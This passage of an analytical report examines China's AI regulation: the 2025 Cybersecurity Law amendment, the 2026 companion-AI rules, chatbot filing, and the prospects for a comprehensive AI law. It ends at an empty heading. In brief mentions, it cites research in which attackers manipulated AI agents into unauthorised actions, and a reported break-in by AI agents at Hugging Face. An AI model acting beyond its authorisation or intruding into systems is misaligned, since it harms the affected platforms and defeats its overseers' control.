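The NPCSC adopted the Cybersecurity Law amendment on 28 October 2025. Zou (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, quotes the main paragraph of the amendment's AI article, Article 20. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms, develops training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. These are all tasks for the state, and the paragraph places no duties on companies such as chatbot providers.

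Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the NPCSC's working body, presented the amendment as a way to balance development and security (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The main practical use of the amendment's AI article may be to support lower-level rules, since regulators who want to create new duties by ministry rule can now cite a law that mentions AI supervision. It is a weak legal basis, though, because it does not specify whom the regulators may supervise or how.

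The rest of the amendment affects companies more directly. It raised fines for cybersecurity violations, and serious offenders can lose their business licences, according to Xinhua (2025).

### The rules of 2026

The companion AI measures are the most detailed of the new rules. Five bodies issued them as a ministerial order on 10 April 2026 (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools.

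Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains the measures article by article. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Every two hours, they must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reported that the measures also prohibit flattering users excessively or manipulating them emotionally into unreasonable decisions.

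Content rules written for search engines and social media could not easily address such harms, because a conversation can make someone dependent without containing an illegal sentence. This is a fair argument for narrow rules. The regulators published a draft in December 2025, and binding rules took effect less than seven months later.

The ethics measures cover a wider range of activities. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up committees and review that work. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. Latham & Watkins date the measures to 20 March, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 April. These are probably the dates of signing and publication, respectively.

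In November the industry ministry turned to phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an AI agent (software that can carry out tasks in other apps). Manufacturers must assess the risks, and they need an expert assessment before sending certain updates to devices already in use. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

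Other rules are still drafts. In April the Cyberspace Administration proposed measures on "digital virtual humans", such as computer-generated presenters. The measures would divide duties among technology suppliers, service providers, users and platforms. In August, Chen Bing's *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) was still calling for their adoption.

### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed broader legislation before any of the national rules on generative AI existed. The standing committees of the two cities' people's congresses each adopted regulations on the AI industry in 2022. Most of the provisions concern funding, data, computing power and talent.

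Shenzhen's regulations let companies try out low-risk products that don't yet have a national or local standard. Shanghai's regulations call for a list of high-risk products that need a compliance review, with lighter controls on the rest. The CASS team later proposed a similar division for the whole country.

These regulations apply only locally. Shanghai's cannot contradict national laws or State Council regulations, while Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, may depart from them within the limits of its authorisation. A chatbot company in either city must still complete the national filing. The local regulations are useful to national lawmakers mostly as experience, and Zhi Zhenfeng, a CASS law scholar, counts local and trial legislation among the sources for a future comprehensive law.

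### One chatbot's path through the rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains its own language model and wants to offer a general chatbot to the public. A few months later it plans to add a "virtual friend".

1. **Training.** The company must obtain its data lawfully and respect intellectual property and personal information. It does not need to file the model under the generative AI measures while it uses it only internally, but the work may need an ethics review.
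2. **Security assessment.** Before release, the company tests the chatbot and writes a report. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful or harmful answers.
3. **Filing.** The company applies through the provincial internet regulator, and the national regulator completes the filing. McLellan and colleagues' finding that regulators treat this step more like licensing matters here, because the company may have to keep changing its model until they are satisfied. The company also files its algorithm under the 2022 rules.
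4. **Launch.** The company verifies users' identities, labels the chatbot's output and handles complaints. It must also display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product page.
5. **The virtual friend.** Adding this feature requires another security assessment, which covers emergencies, children and older users. The company must repeat it when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the company has completed the required assessments and filings.
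6. **Penalties.** If the virtual friend breaks the companion rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can stop the service and impose a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The maximum rises to RMB 200,000 if the breach endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

The third step is easier for a company that builds its chatbot on another company's filed model. If the chatbot connects directly to that model, the company only has to register the chatbot with the local regulator.

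By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by about two thirds, so more companies are building on models that someone else has already filed.

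The count includes only services that completed the filing process, so it doesn't show how many the regulators rejected or delayed. It does show that the system can handle a large number of filings. Of the 133 services filed in September and October, three ran on phones and only one offered human-like interaction.

Regulators have also begun to enforce the labelling rules. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), lists a February crackdown on false information without AI labels. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against two ByteDance video and image apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

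The fines in the sixth step are small for a large technology company. A 2021 State Council notice normally limits fines created by ministry rules to RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 for certain breaches that cause harm, including harm to life and health. The companion measures already use both maximums. The much higher fines in the Personal Information Protection Law apply only to mishandling personal data. For many companies, suspension of the service is a more serious threat than the fines.

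### The gaps, and what it would take to fill them

Zhi named several gaps in the rules in an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026). Zhi supports making narrow rules first and a comprehensive law once lawmakers better understand the technology and its uses. A gap is therefore not automatically a reason to pass an AI law, and a State Council regulation would be enough to fill several of them.

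**Liability.** Zhi wants clearer responsibilities for developers, providers and users, and better remedies for people who suffer harm. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the companion measures, for example, do not define the regulated companies clearly enough, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. If a virtual friend built on another company's model encourages self-harm, the fault may lie in the model, the character's design or both.

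Ministries could clarify the regulatory duties by amending a rule. Courts can settle many disputes under the Civil Code. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes that address face swapping and voice cloning, according to Zou. But the Civil Code allows a presumption of fault, or liability without fault, only where a law provides for it. The reversed burden of proof in both academic drafts would therefore need a law, though lawmakers could add it to an existing one.

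**Training data.** The current rules require training data to be lawful but don't settle when training on copyrighted works is lawful. Zhi thinks the industry's most serious shortage is of rules on data. The State Council could add such rules without the legislature, because the Copyright Law lets administrative regulations add exceptions to copyright, and the Personal Information Protection Law lets them add grounds for processing personal data. An exception that conflicted with other parts of either law would still require amending that law.

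Ministry rules cannot create such exceptions, but they can add restrictions within existing law. For example, the companion measures generally require providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' chats.

**Data ownership.** Zhi called for rules on property rights in the data that companies collect, combine and sell, and on how that data is traded and the profits divided. The government can organise data exchanges and model contracts through rules that rank below a law. Companies can already agree by contract on who may use a dataset, but the contract does not bind an outsider who copies the data. Under the Civil Code, only a law can create a new type of property right, so full ownership of data would need one. It would fit more naturally in a law on data than in a law on AI, since the same question arises for maps, medical records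 and sales figures.

**Division of work among regulators.** The deep synthesis provisions make the Cyberspace Administration responsible for coordination, while telecoms and police authorities supervise within their own fields. The later rules involve different groups of ministries. The virtual friend could involve the Cyberspace Administration over its content, the industry ministry if a phone maker installs it as an agent, and the market regulator over unfair sales practices.

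Chen Bing called for several regulators to supervise virtual humans through a joint mechanism. Dai Xin of Peking University went further in the Legal Daily interview, saying AI legislation should concentrate on who decides what and by which procedure. The State Council can assign much of this work itself. A new law is necessary only to transfer a power that an existing law gives to a particular body.

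**The rules have low legal rank.** The drafters of the companion measures had to base them on laws about other subjects, a point that *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026) made about the draft. Zhi proposed moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments into higher-ranking legislation when the time is right. This would allow larger fines and give filing a firmer legal basis, because ministry rules cannot create permits, yet regulators treat filing much like a permit.

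An administrative regulation would solve most of this, and one is already being drafted. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a second draft revision of the State Council's internet information rules, which date from 2000. In its notice, the regulator cites the amended Cybersecurity Law as one reason for the new draft.

The draft has a section on AI services that requires labels on synthetic content and prohibits anyone from maliciously removing them, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). It also restricts the use of algorithms to manipulate public opinion or evade supervision. If the State Council adopts the revision, some of the main AI duties will have a higher legal rank than ministry rules, even without an AI law. But the draft covers internet information, so it is poorly suited to rules on medical errors or robot accidents, and criminal penalties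 would still need a law.

Most existing duties begin when a company offers a service to the public, and they depend on the content the service produces or its influence on public opinion. None has a threshold based on what a model can do. A company could therefore develop a very capable model and use it internally without filing it under the generative AI measures.

The ethics measures apply to research before a system is released. According to the IAPP, an August 2025 draft reserved expert review for activities such as work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on automated decisions with major safety or health effects. That list could cover some powerful systems, but the company's own ethics committee would first have to recognise the danger.

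AI agents make the gap more important. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes security research in which attackers manipulated agents into unauthorised actions, and notes that earlier Chinese rules gave little guidance on agents. During the debate on the Cybersecurity Law, NPCSC member Hao Ping asked for forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring of AI. According to Mills, the Cyberspace Administration's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, extends to agents and open-source models. Earlier editions were guidance that companies could legally ignore.

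Regulators could start by using a lower-ranking rule to add tests for dangerous capabilities to the security assessment for services offered to the public. Testing models that companies use only internally would need a firmer legal basis than Article 20, but the State Council could provide one in an administrative regulation.

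## What did the State Council commit to in May 2026?

In its 2025 plan, the State Council had one short sentence on "legislative work" for AI. In the plan it published on 11 May 2026, it replaced that sentence with a longer one, again without naming a bill. The new sentence is in the plan's preface and makes three promises:

1. To improve the governance of AI (完善人工智能治理).
2. To speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法).
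3. To speed up improvements to legislation that secures AI's "common elements" (共性要素) and regulates its key uses. The named elements are data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security and supply-chain security.

Legal Daily printed the first two promises in Chinese, and CASS law scholar Zhi Zhenfeng gave the wording of the third in the same article.

### What the words cover

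The first promise is the vaguest. In Chinese policy, "governance" includes ethics guidelines, technical standards and enforcement, so the government could improve it without new legislation.

In the second promise, the State Council added "speed up" (加快) and "comprehensive" (综合性) to its 2025 wording. "Comprehensive" is the more important addition because comprehensive legislation has to cover AI as a whole. Another ministry rule on chatbots, which would have satisfied the 2025 wording, would no longer be enough.

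In May 2026 the State Council used the word 立法 ("legislation"), which it also uses for its own administrative regulations. In 2023 and 2024 it had written 人工智能法 ("Artificial Intelligence Law"). The new wording still does not promise a law in the strict sense, and a general AI regulation signed by the Premier would fulfill the commitment.

Outbound investment had a similar untitled entry in 2025. In the 2026 plan, as translated by China IP Law Update, it has a title and three drafting bodies, but as a State Council regulation. A subject without a title can therefore get one within a year, and "legislation" can mean a regulation rather than a law.

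AI may not follow the same route. The NPCSC lists the healthy development of AI among its own projects, which suggests that officials expect the legislature to act at some point. Some of the academics' proposals would also need a law.

English versions of the third promise differ on speed. China IP Law Update says only that this legislation "will be improved". MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) says the cabinet will expedite the improvements, which matches the Chinese that Zhi quoted (加快完善). The State Council therefore promised to speed up both the comprehensive and the narrower legislation, but did not say which should come first.

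The other difference is over "property rights" (产权), which China IP Law Update translates as intellectual property rights and MLex as data property rights. The Chinese term can cover both. Full ownership of data would require a law, so the two translations imply quite different amounts of work.

Much of the third promise is about giving the industry what it needs. The State Council wants legislation to "secure" (保障) the elements and "regulate" (规范) the uses. The elements include algorithms, even though China's existing rules on algorithms mostly restrict what companies can do with them.

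### No bill, no drafter and no date

The project list attached to the State Council's plan includes the 14 bills for submission and 28 preparatory bills, along with 24 administrative regulations to make or revise that year and about 50 more regulations in preparation. None of these roughly 115 titles mentions AI. Xinhua's English summary of the State Council's and NPCSC's plans doesn't mention it either.

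The State Council could easily have restored the AI law to the preparatory list in 2026, since an entry there would not have committed it to a drafter or a deadline. A general tidying of the list might explain the law's omission in 2025, but in 2026 the list grew from 25 bills to 28. The Pharmacists Law, which had also disappeared from the plan by 2025, came back, but the AI law did not.

The government has not explained this. It may not have decided whether it wants a law or a regulation, in which case a title would be premature. It may also have wanted to avoid repeating the misreporting of 2023. The first explanation fits the open wording of the sentence better, but both are guesses.

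The 2026 plan also does not show who is leading the work on an AI law, although it names at least one drafting body for each of the 14 bills for submission and the 24 regulations. In 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work on the AI law.

The State Council put the Ministry of Justice on the drafting team for several other subjects that cut across ministries. The ministry is drafting the outbound investment regulation with the planning and commerce authorities, and the unified national market regulation with the planning agency. It would be a plausible choice for AI too, because who supervises the industry matters less to it than to the science ministry or the internet regulator.

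Bills formally listed for submission tend to advance. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) found that of the 16 bills listed for submission in the 2025 plan, only four were still pending in the 2026 plan. Even those four were advancing. The water ministry released its revision of the Water Law for public comment on 30 April 2026, and a State Council meeting provisionally approved the revised central bank law on 21 May. Few of the preparatory bills from 2023 had advanced as quickly.

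### Where the third promise has projects behind it

Some elements of the third promise match projects that the State Council listed. The State Council does not link these projects to AI in its list, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Element or use | Listed project | Status in the 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Revised measures on internet information services | To be made or revised in 2026; three drafting bodies |
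| Network security | Regulation on graded protection of networks | In preparation |
| Supply-chain security | State Council regulation on industrial and supply chains | To be made or revised in 2026; Ministry of Justice and China Law Society |
| Property rights | Revised regulation on chip layout designs | To be made or revised in 2026; intellectual property office |
| Property rights | Revised implementing regulation for the Copyright Law | In preparation |
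| Key uses | Revised Road Traffic Safety Law, a possible place for rules on self-driving cars | Bill for submission; Ministry of Public Security |
| Data, computing power, algorithms | None with a matching title | – |

The first project is most clearly linked to AI, because the draft the Cyberspace Administration published in July has a section on AI services. A company looking for new AI duties that might soon bind it would learn more from that project than from the promise of comprehensive legislation.

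The last row is a little surprising, since both academic drafts based their support for industry on these three elements. The State Council may intend to cover them in the comprehensive legislation or leave them to ministry rules, which do not appear in its plan.

### How an unlisted law could still arrive

The list ends with three open-ended entries, and an AI law could fall under two of them. One covers projects "urgently needed" for several purposes, including national security and the development of "new productive forces" (新质生产力), the official term for growth based on advanced technology. Chinese officials and state media routinely describe AI as one of the main sources of this growth. The other covers any other project that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. The remaining entry is for the armed forces.

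If the Party leadership decided in the autumn that it wanted an AI law quickly, the State Council could, without changing its published plan, choose a drafter, have the Ministry of Justice review the text, and send it to the legislature.

The legislature's 2026 plan similarly leaves room for unlisted bills. The NPC Standing Committee says it will schedule them "at the appropriate time" if they are needed to carry out Party decisions in certain fields. Those fields now include new productive forces, which were not on the list in 2024. The committee also promised to add new projects promptly when Party decisions call for them.

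These clauses mean that the missing bill title is not a legal obstacle, but they cover dozens of other subjects and don't indicate how likely a bill on any of them is.

### Four years of wording

The table shows both bodies' entries side by side. For 2023, it uses the NPCSC's five-year plan, released that September. The levels follow the five-step scale for annual plans.

| Year | State Council's wording | State Council's placement | NPCSC's wording | NPCSC's placement |
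|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare to submit the draft Artificial Intelligence Law (预备提请) | Level 2, preparatory bill | Advance innovation and the healthy development of AI (推进) | Closing paragraph of Category I, no bill title |
| 2024 | The same | Level 2, preparatory bill | Research legislative projects on the healthy development of AI (研究) | Level 1, end of the preparatory list |
| 2025 | Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI (推进) | Level 1, text only | Press ahead with research and drafting on such projects (抓紧开展调研和起草) | Level 1, end of the preparatory list |
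| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI (加快推进) | Level 1, text only | The same as in 2025 | Level 1, end of the preparatory list |

The State Council's wording became more forceful between 2025 and 2026, but the project stayed at level 1, below its place in 2023 and 2024. The earlier phrase, "prepare to submit", referred to a definite act, sending a named bill to the legislature, so an observer could check whether the State Council had done it. "Speed up" sounds stronger, but there is no comparable test for whether the State Council has sped up legislation.

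The NPCSC changed almost nothing except the subjects listed alongside AI. It added support for agriculture and narrowed the subject of illegal conduct online to online abuse. All of these subjects come after 22 titled bills.

The NPCSC had an opportunity to change its entry. Its leaders approved the plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, three weeks before publication. By then the Party had set its priorities for the next five years and the Congress had held its annual session. The plan's overview of the year's main laws covers fields from finance and welfare to the environment and foreign affairs, but not technology.

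### From the Party's recommendations to the plan

The Party's Central Committee had returned to AI legislation in October 2025 in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It called for stronger AI governance and for improvements to "the relevant laws and regulations" (相关法律法规), policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. The list matched the one in Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech, but the committee dropped Xi's call for speed. Neither list included a unified AI law.

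In March 2026 the full Congress approved the outline of the five-year plan, which turned the Party's recommendations into a state plan. Such an outline sets goals for the whole government but doesn't put a bill on the legislature's agenda. Ministries and lawmakers depend on the legislative plans for that. The NPCSC began its 2026 legislative plan by noting that this was the first year of the new five-year period.

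Statements on AI law at the March session were about research. Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, delivered its yearly work report on 9 March. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026 agenda* (2026), the legislature promised to make a financial law and a law against cross-border corruption, and to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Price Law. On AI, it promised to step up research on legislation, and it had promised much the same in its work report a year earlier.

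NPCSC member Xu Anbiao gave Global Times one reason for going slowly. Xu called AI legislation a problem for the whole world and said that lawmakers had to balance regulating the technology with protecting it. This is difficult, but it was just as difficult in 2023, when the State Council named a bill.

Justice Minister He Rong was slightly more forceful three days after Zhao's report. According to Xinhua, the minister said the government would "accelerate research" on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy, to encourage innovation while guarding against risks. The minister also said China would introduce regulations on airspace management that year. When the State Council published its plan two months later, the airspace regulation was only in preparation. Even a promise with a year attached did not secure a place among that year's projects, and the minister had given no date for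 AI legislation.

Between 12 March and 11 May, the official wording went from "research on legislation" to "comprehensive legislation", its clearest change in those months. No official is known to have explained it. Because the State Council and the legislature coordinate their plans, the legislature's leaders probably knew about the stronger wording when they left their own entry unchanged.

### The Ministry of Justice puts "research" back

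Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng described the year's legislative work at a press conference on 27 May, 16 days after the plan came out. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported that the ministry had put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda and that the Supreme People's Court had put rules for deciding AI cases on its own agenda.

Wu's Chinese wording was a little more cautious than that headline. Huanqiu reported that Wu promised to 加快研究推进 (roughly, "speed up the study and advancement of") comprehensive AI legislation. The State Council's plan uses 加快推进, without 研究 ("study" or "research").

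Wu's use of "research" (研究) is limited evidence of how far the work had come, because Chinese officials often use 研究推进 as a stock phrase and Wu was summarising a long plan in a short speech. But Wu's ministry compiles the plan, so Wu was in a good position to know, and He Rong had used "research" too.

Wu's wording on other legislation is better evidence of what the government committed to on AI. Wu said the government would "make" (制定) a regulation on the unified national market and "amend" (修改) the customs law. The State Council's list includes both projects and names their drafters. Wu promised to "study and advance" legislation only for AI and the low-altitude economy, and the list has no bill on either. In March, Zhao had also distinguished between laws to make or revise and a subject to research.

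Wu also praised the "small, fast and nimble" approach for letting the government respond quickly. Examples included rules on supplying international cruise ships and on intellectual property disputes with foreign parties. This approach is close to the opposite of comprehensive legislation, but the second and third promises suggest that the State Council could pursue both at once.

### Real acceleration or continued study?

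The argument for real acceleration rests mainly on the word "comprehensive". The State Council could have repeated its 2025 sentence, which would have let ministries carry on with narrow rules. Instead, it raised expectations in a document that also needed the Party's consent. The Central Committee approved the plan, according to techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, a newsletter on AI regulation. Officials probably would not have put the word through that process by accident. It was still in use in November, when Caixin reported that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

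A bill can also move quickly without being listed by title in the plan, as the draft law on cyberbullying did. That bill is a poor guide to how long an AI law would take, because cyberbullying is a single, familiar harm and one regulator could take charge of the draft. An AI law would have to set duties for developers, hospitals, banks and phone makers, and would probably change what several regulators do.

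More evidence points to continued study. The State Council named no AI bill, although it restored a different bill that had been missing. The NPCSC revised its plan in April and kept its old wording on AI. Zhao, He and Wu all spoke of research, Wu after the plan came out.

Zhi's reading in Legal Daily also points this way. Asked about the latest progress, Zhi cited both plans as a sign that China was advancing "high-quality" AI legislation. But Zhi wants narrow rules to come first, and thinks the right time for a unified law depends on how well lawmakers understand three things:

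- how AI itself develops;
- how companies use it, so that lawmakers know what to regulate and how strictly;
- how the existing rules and their enforcement work in practice.

Zhi does not speak for the government, and it is not obvious when lawmakers could declare any of these conditions met. The government could always justify waiting by finding that one was missing, or it could move quickly by deciding that it had learned enough from three years of regulating generative AI.

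The two readings can be reconciled, because "speed up" describes the pace of work, not how close it is to completion. The last known text was the science ministry's framework draft of 2024, and officials could work on it much faster and still need a long time to produce a bill that all the ministries accept. The May sentence most likely means that the State Council again wants legislation covering AI as a whole and has told officials to hurry the preparatory work, but has not settled the legislation's form or who will write it. That is a firmer commitment to the aim than in 2025, but procedurally it is still weaker than the June 2023 entry, when the AI law was one of 34 named bills.

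## When could an AI law be passed?

The government has not published a draft AI law. By early December 2026, almost seven months after the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, officials had not named a drafter or announced a hearing, and no AI bill had reached the NPCSC's agenda. There is no official timetable, so any estimate has to be based on how long other Chinese laws have taken.

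### What has happened since June 2026

The NPCSC met in June, August and November. The June session had ten bills, according to NPC Observer, on subjects such as finance, the central bank, government procurement and trademarks. Xinhua named all ten bills at the August session, and none is an AI law, though the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. In November the NPCSC ratified a treaty to establish an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online, but this was not a step toward a domestic law.

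The most forceful statements came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for the "Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The State Council had removed that title from its plan in 2025. A misquotation is unlikely, because a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, gives the law the same title.

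On 3 November another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would draw on its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法), according to Caixin. This legislation would form the main framework of China's AI rules. The government would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses.

Wang promised regular reviews of the rules, transition periods for companies and trial schemes for individual industries, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

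Most of this repeats the State Council's May commitment. The new word is "basic" (基础性), which may indicate who will draft the law, since the legislature's own bodies can draft "basic" and "comprehensive" laws instead of a ministry. But officials use these words loosely, and Wang did not mention a drafter. Wang also spoke of "legislation", so the agency did not keep the title Jiang used in July.

The planning agency is the third government body to be publicly linked to the project, after the science and justice ministries. None has publicly claimed responsibility for the current text, if there is one.

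Academics have been quicker. In October, Zhejiang University's law school and three other institutes released version 1.0 of an expert draft, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). Like the CASS Model Law and the Scholars' Draft, it has no official status.

Provinces and cities are also legislating. Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a magazine run by Xinhua, describes drafts at different stages:

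- Guangzhou was about to hold a third reading.
- Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun their first.
- Guangdong province and Hangzhou had just consulted the public.

Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Draft, told the magazine that these local laws were exploratory steps toward national ones. If national lawmakers want to see how the local laws work in practice, they have a reason to wait, because most of those laws will have had little testing before 2028. But others interviewed for the article wanted faster national legislation, because local laws cannot settle matters such as citizens' rights or who is responsible for an AI system.

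The courts have slightly reduced the pressure to pass an AI law. The Supreme People's Court's September opinions on AI disputes have 24 articles, and Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) presents them as a way to fill the gap while China has no such law. Judges have to decide AI cases with or without one, and the more questions they can answer under existing law, the less urgent a new one is.

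Some supporters of an AI law do not want it passed quickly. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among scholars that China should not expect one all-embracing law in a single step. Several cited the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology's risks are hard to foresee while it is still easy to regulate, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to regulate. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, called during the March session for "steady" progress on an AI law.

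### What the completion rates can and cannot show

The previous two legislatures completed, on average, about 75% of the Category I projects in their five-year plans and 25% of those in Category II, according to NPC Observer, which gives AI the same priority as a titled Category I project. The 75% rate counts every project for which the legislature reviewed a bill, whether or not the bill passed, so it may overstate the chance of an AI law by the end of the term in March 2028.

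That would be much too high, partly because reviewing a bill is easier than passing it. When the last legislature's term ended, 15 bills were still pending.

It is also unclear what would count as completing the AI project. A project that names a bill is complete when the legislature takes up that bill, but the five-year plan mentions only the healthy development of AI. The NPCSC could argue that it has already acted on this by adding an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. The similar paragraph in the previous plan doesn't provide a completion rate either, because it named broad fields instead of bills.

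The 75% figure also covers a full five-year term, and about three quarters of the current term is over. Many of the projects counted in the 75% would have reached the legislature by this point. An AI law without a public draft looks more like the 17 Category I projects (about a quarter of the total) that the last legislature never reviewed.

### How long comparable laws took

Four earlier laws on digital technology are the closest comparisons. The table shows the number of full months from the start of each law's first reading to its final vote.

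| Law | First reading | Passage | Months | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2015 | November 2016 | 16 | 3 |
| E-Commerce Law | December 2016 | August 2018 | 20 | 4 |
| Data Security Law | June 2020 | June 2021 | 11 | 3 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | October 2020 | August 2021 | 10 | 3 |

The legislature's own bodies organised the drafting of all four laws. An NPC committee handled the E-Commerce Law, and the NPCSC's working body handled the others. These bodies still had to consult ministries, but they did not have to wait for a ministry to finish a text and send it through the State Council. The AI law may take longer than these laws did if a ministry remains in charge of drafting it.

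A bill can also take years to reach its first reading. The NPCSC listed the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law by title in its September 2018 plan and began reviewing them 21 and 25 months later, respectively. The NPC committee started work on the E-Commerce Law in late 2013, three years before its first reading. The State Council first named an AI law in June 2023, and 42 months later the NPCSC has no bill.

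All four laws in the table passed. The Telecommunications Law is not in the table because it has never had a first reading. After decades of drafting, the NPC Standing Committee still lists it as preparatory. Anyone who estimates a date from the table alone assumes that the AI law will not stall in the same way.

The process can also take longer than 20 months. The Financial Stability Law had its first reading in December 2022, and the NPCSC still listed it as under deliberation more than three years later, in the plan it published in May 2026.

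The law on Antarctic activities shows that a finished draft and absence from the legislative plan can both be misleading signs of when a law will pass. An NPC committee reported in October 2022 that it had completed a draft, and suggested that the text was almost ready for review. The NPCSC then left the law out of its five-year plan. Lawmakers were deliberating the bill by December 2025, according to China Daily's *Top legislature convenes standing committee session* (2025). They passed it in November 2026, within the term but four years after the committee reported its draft.

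### A dated example

Suppose the NPCSC holds the first reading of an AI law in late April 2027. The calculation rests on four further assumptions:

- The government chooses a law, not a State Council regulation or another amendment.
- The bill goes through the usual three readings or more, and nobody withdraws it.
- The time to passage falls within the range of the four laws above.
- The NPCSC holds its last regular session of the term in late February 2028, just before the new Congress meets in March.

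With the shortest interval, 10 months, the law would pass in late February 2028, at the last possible session. With the longest, 20 months, it would pass in late December 2028, about nine months after the term ended.

This schedule leaves almost no room for delay. At the pace of the Data Security Law, which took only a month longer, the AI law would miss the February session and be left to the next legislature. If the first reading slipped to June 2027, the law would miss the session even at the pace of the fastest of the four precedents. The February session is also short and mainly prepares for the Congress, although the NPCSC passed a revision of the State Secrets Law at its February 2024 session.

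Even a first reading in April 2027 is optimistic. The State Council provisionally approved the central bank bill on 21 May 2026, and the NPCSC took up central bank reform at the session that began on 23 June. On a similar schedule, the State Council would have to approve an AI bill by about March 2027. That would leave roughly three months for ministries to settle who regulates AI and for the Ministry of Justice to review the result, unless much of this work has already been done privately.

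A bill still pending in March 2028 could pass under the next legislature. The E-Commerce Law had two readings under one legislature and two under the next. Of the 15 bills pending when the last term ended, 14 went into the new five-year plan, and the exception was an amendment that its sponsor had withdrawn. The date matters more if no bill exists by then, because the new legislature would set its own priorities.

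A law could also pass faster than any of the four. The law against cross-border corruption passed in only ten weeks in 2026, after two readings. A short AI law that stated general principles and left the disputed questions to later regulations might pass as quickly, and so might an emergency law after a serious accident. The ifeng article linked the November statement to safety incidents abroad, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but this was the outlet's interpretation, not the agency's.

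A State Council regulation could fulfil the May commitment without any readings, but it could still take years. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the State Council's regulation on network data security in November 2021, and the Premier signed the final version in September 2024.

An AI law could pass before March 2028, but this is unlikely. A first reading by then is much more likely than a final vote. Even passing the law in late 2028 would require the drafting to go well from now on, and passage in 2029 or later would be normal for Chinese legislation.

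### How earlier forecasts turned out

The forecasts that relied on plan entries, such as those of Global Times for 2023 and Akin Gump for 2024, were too early.

Geopolitechs paid more attention to what officials wanted to do first. In July 2024 it forecast no AI law for at least two to three years, which has been correct so far. The third year ends in July 2027, only three months after the first reading in the example above, so the forecast will probably hold until then. It was a fairly safe forecast because "at least" sets no latest date.

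Geopolitechs was less accurate in predicting that the gap would be filled mostly by guidelines, principles and standards. China has issued many of those, but also binding rules with penalties, such as the 2026 measures on companion AI.

A more recent view suggests a longer wait. In the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, the CASS scholar Zhi Zhenfeng listed legal priorities for the next three to five years, and passing a unified law was not among them. This is advice rather than a forecast, but if the government followed it, narrower work could continue until 2029 or even 2031.

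### Signs of real progress, in order

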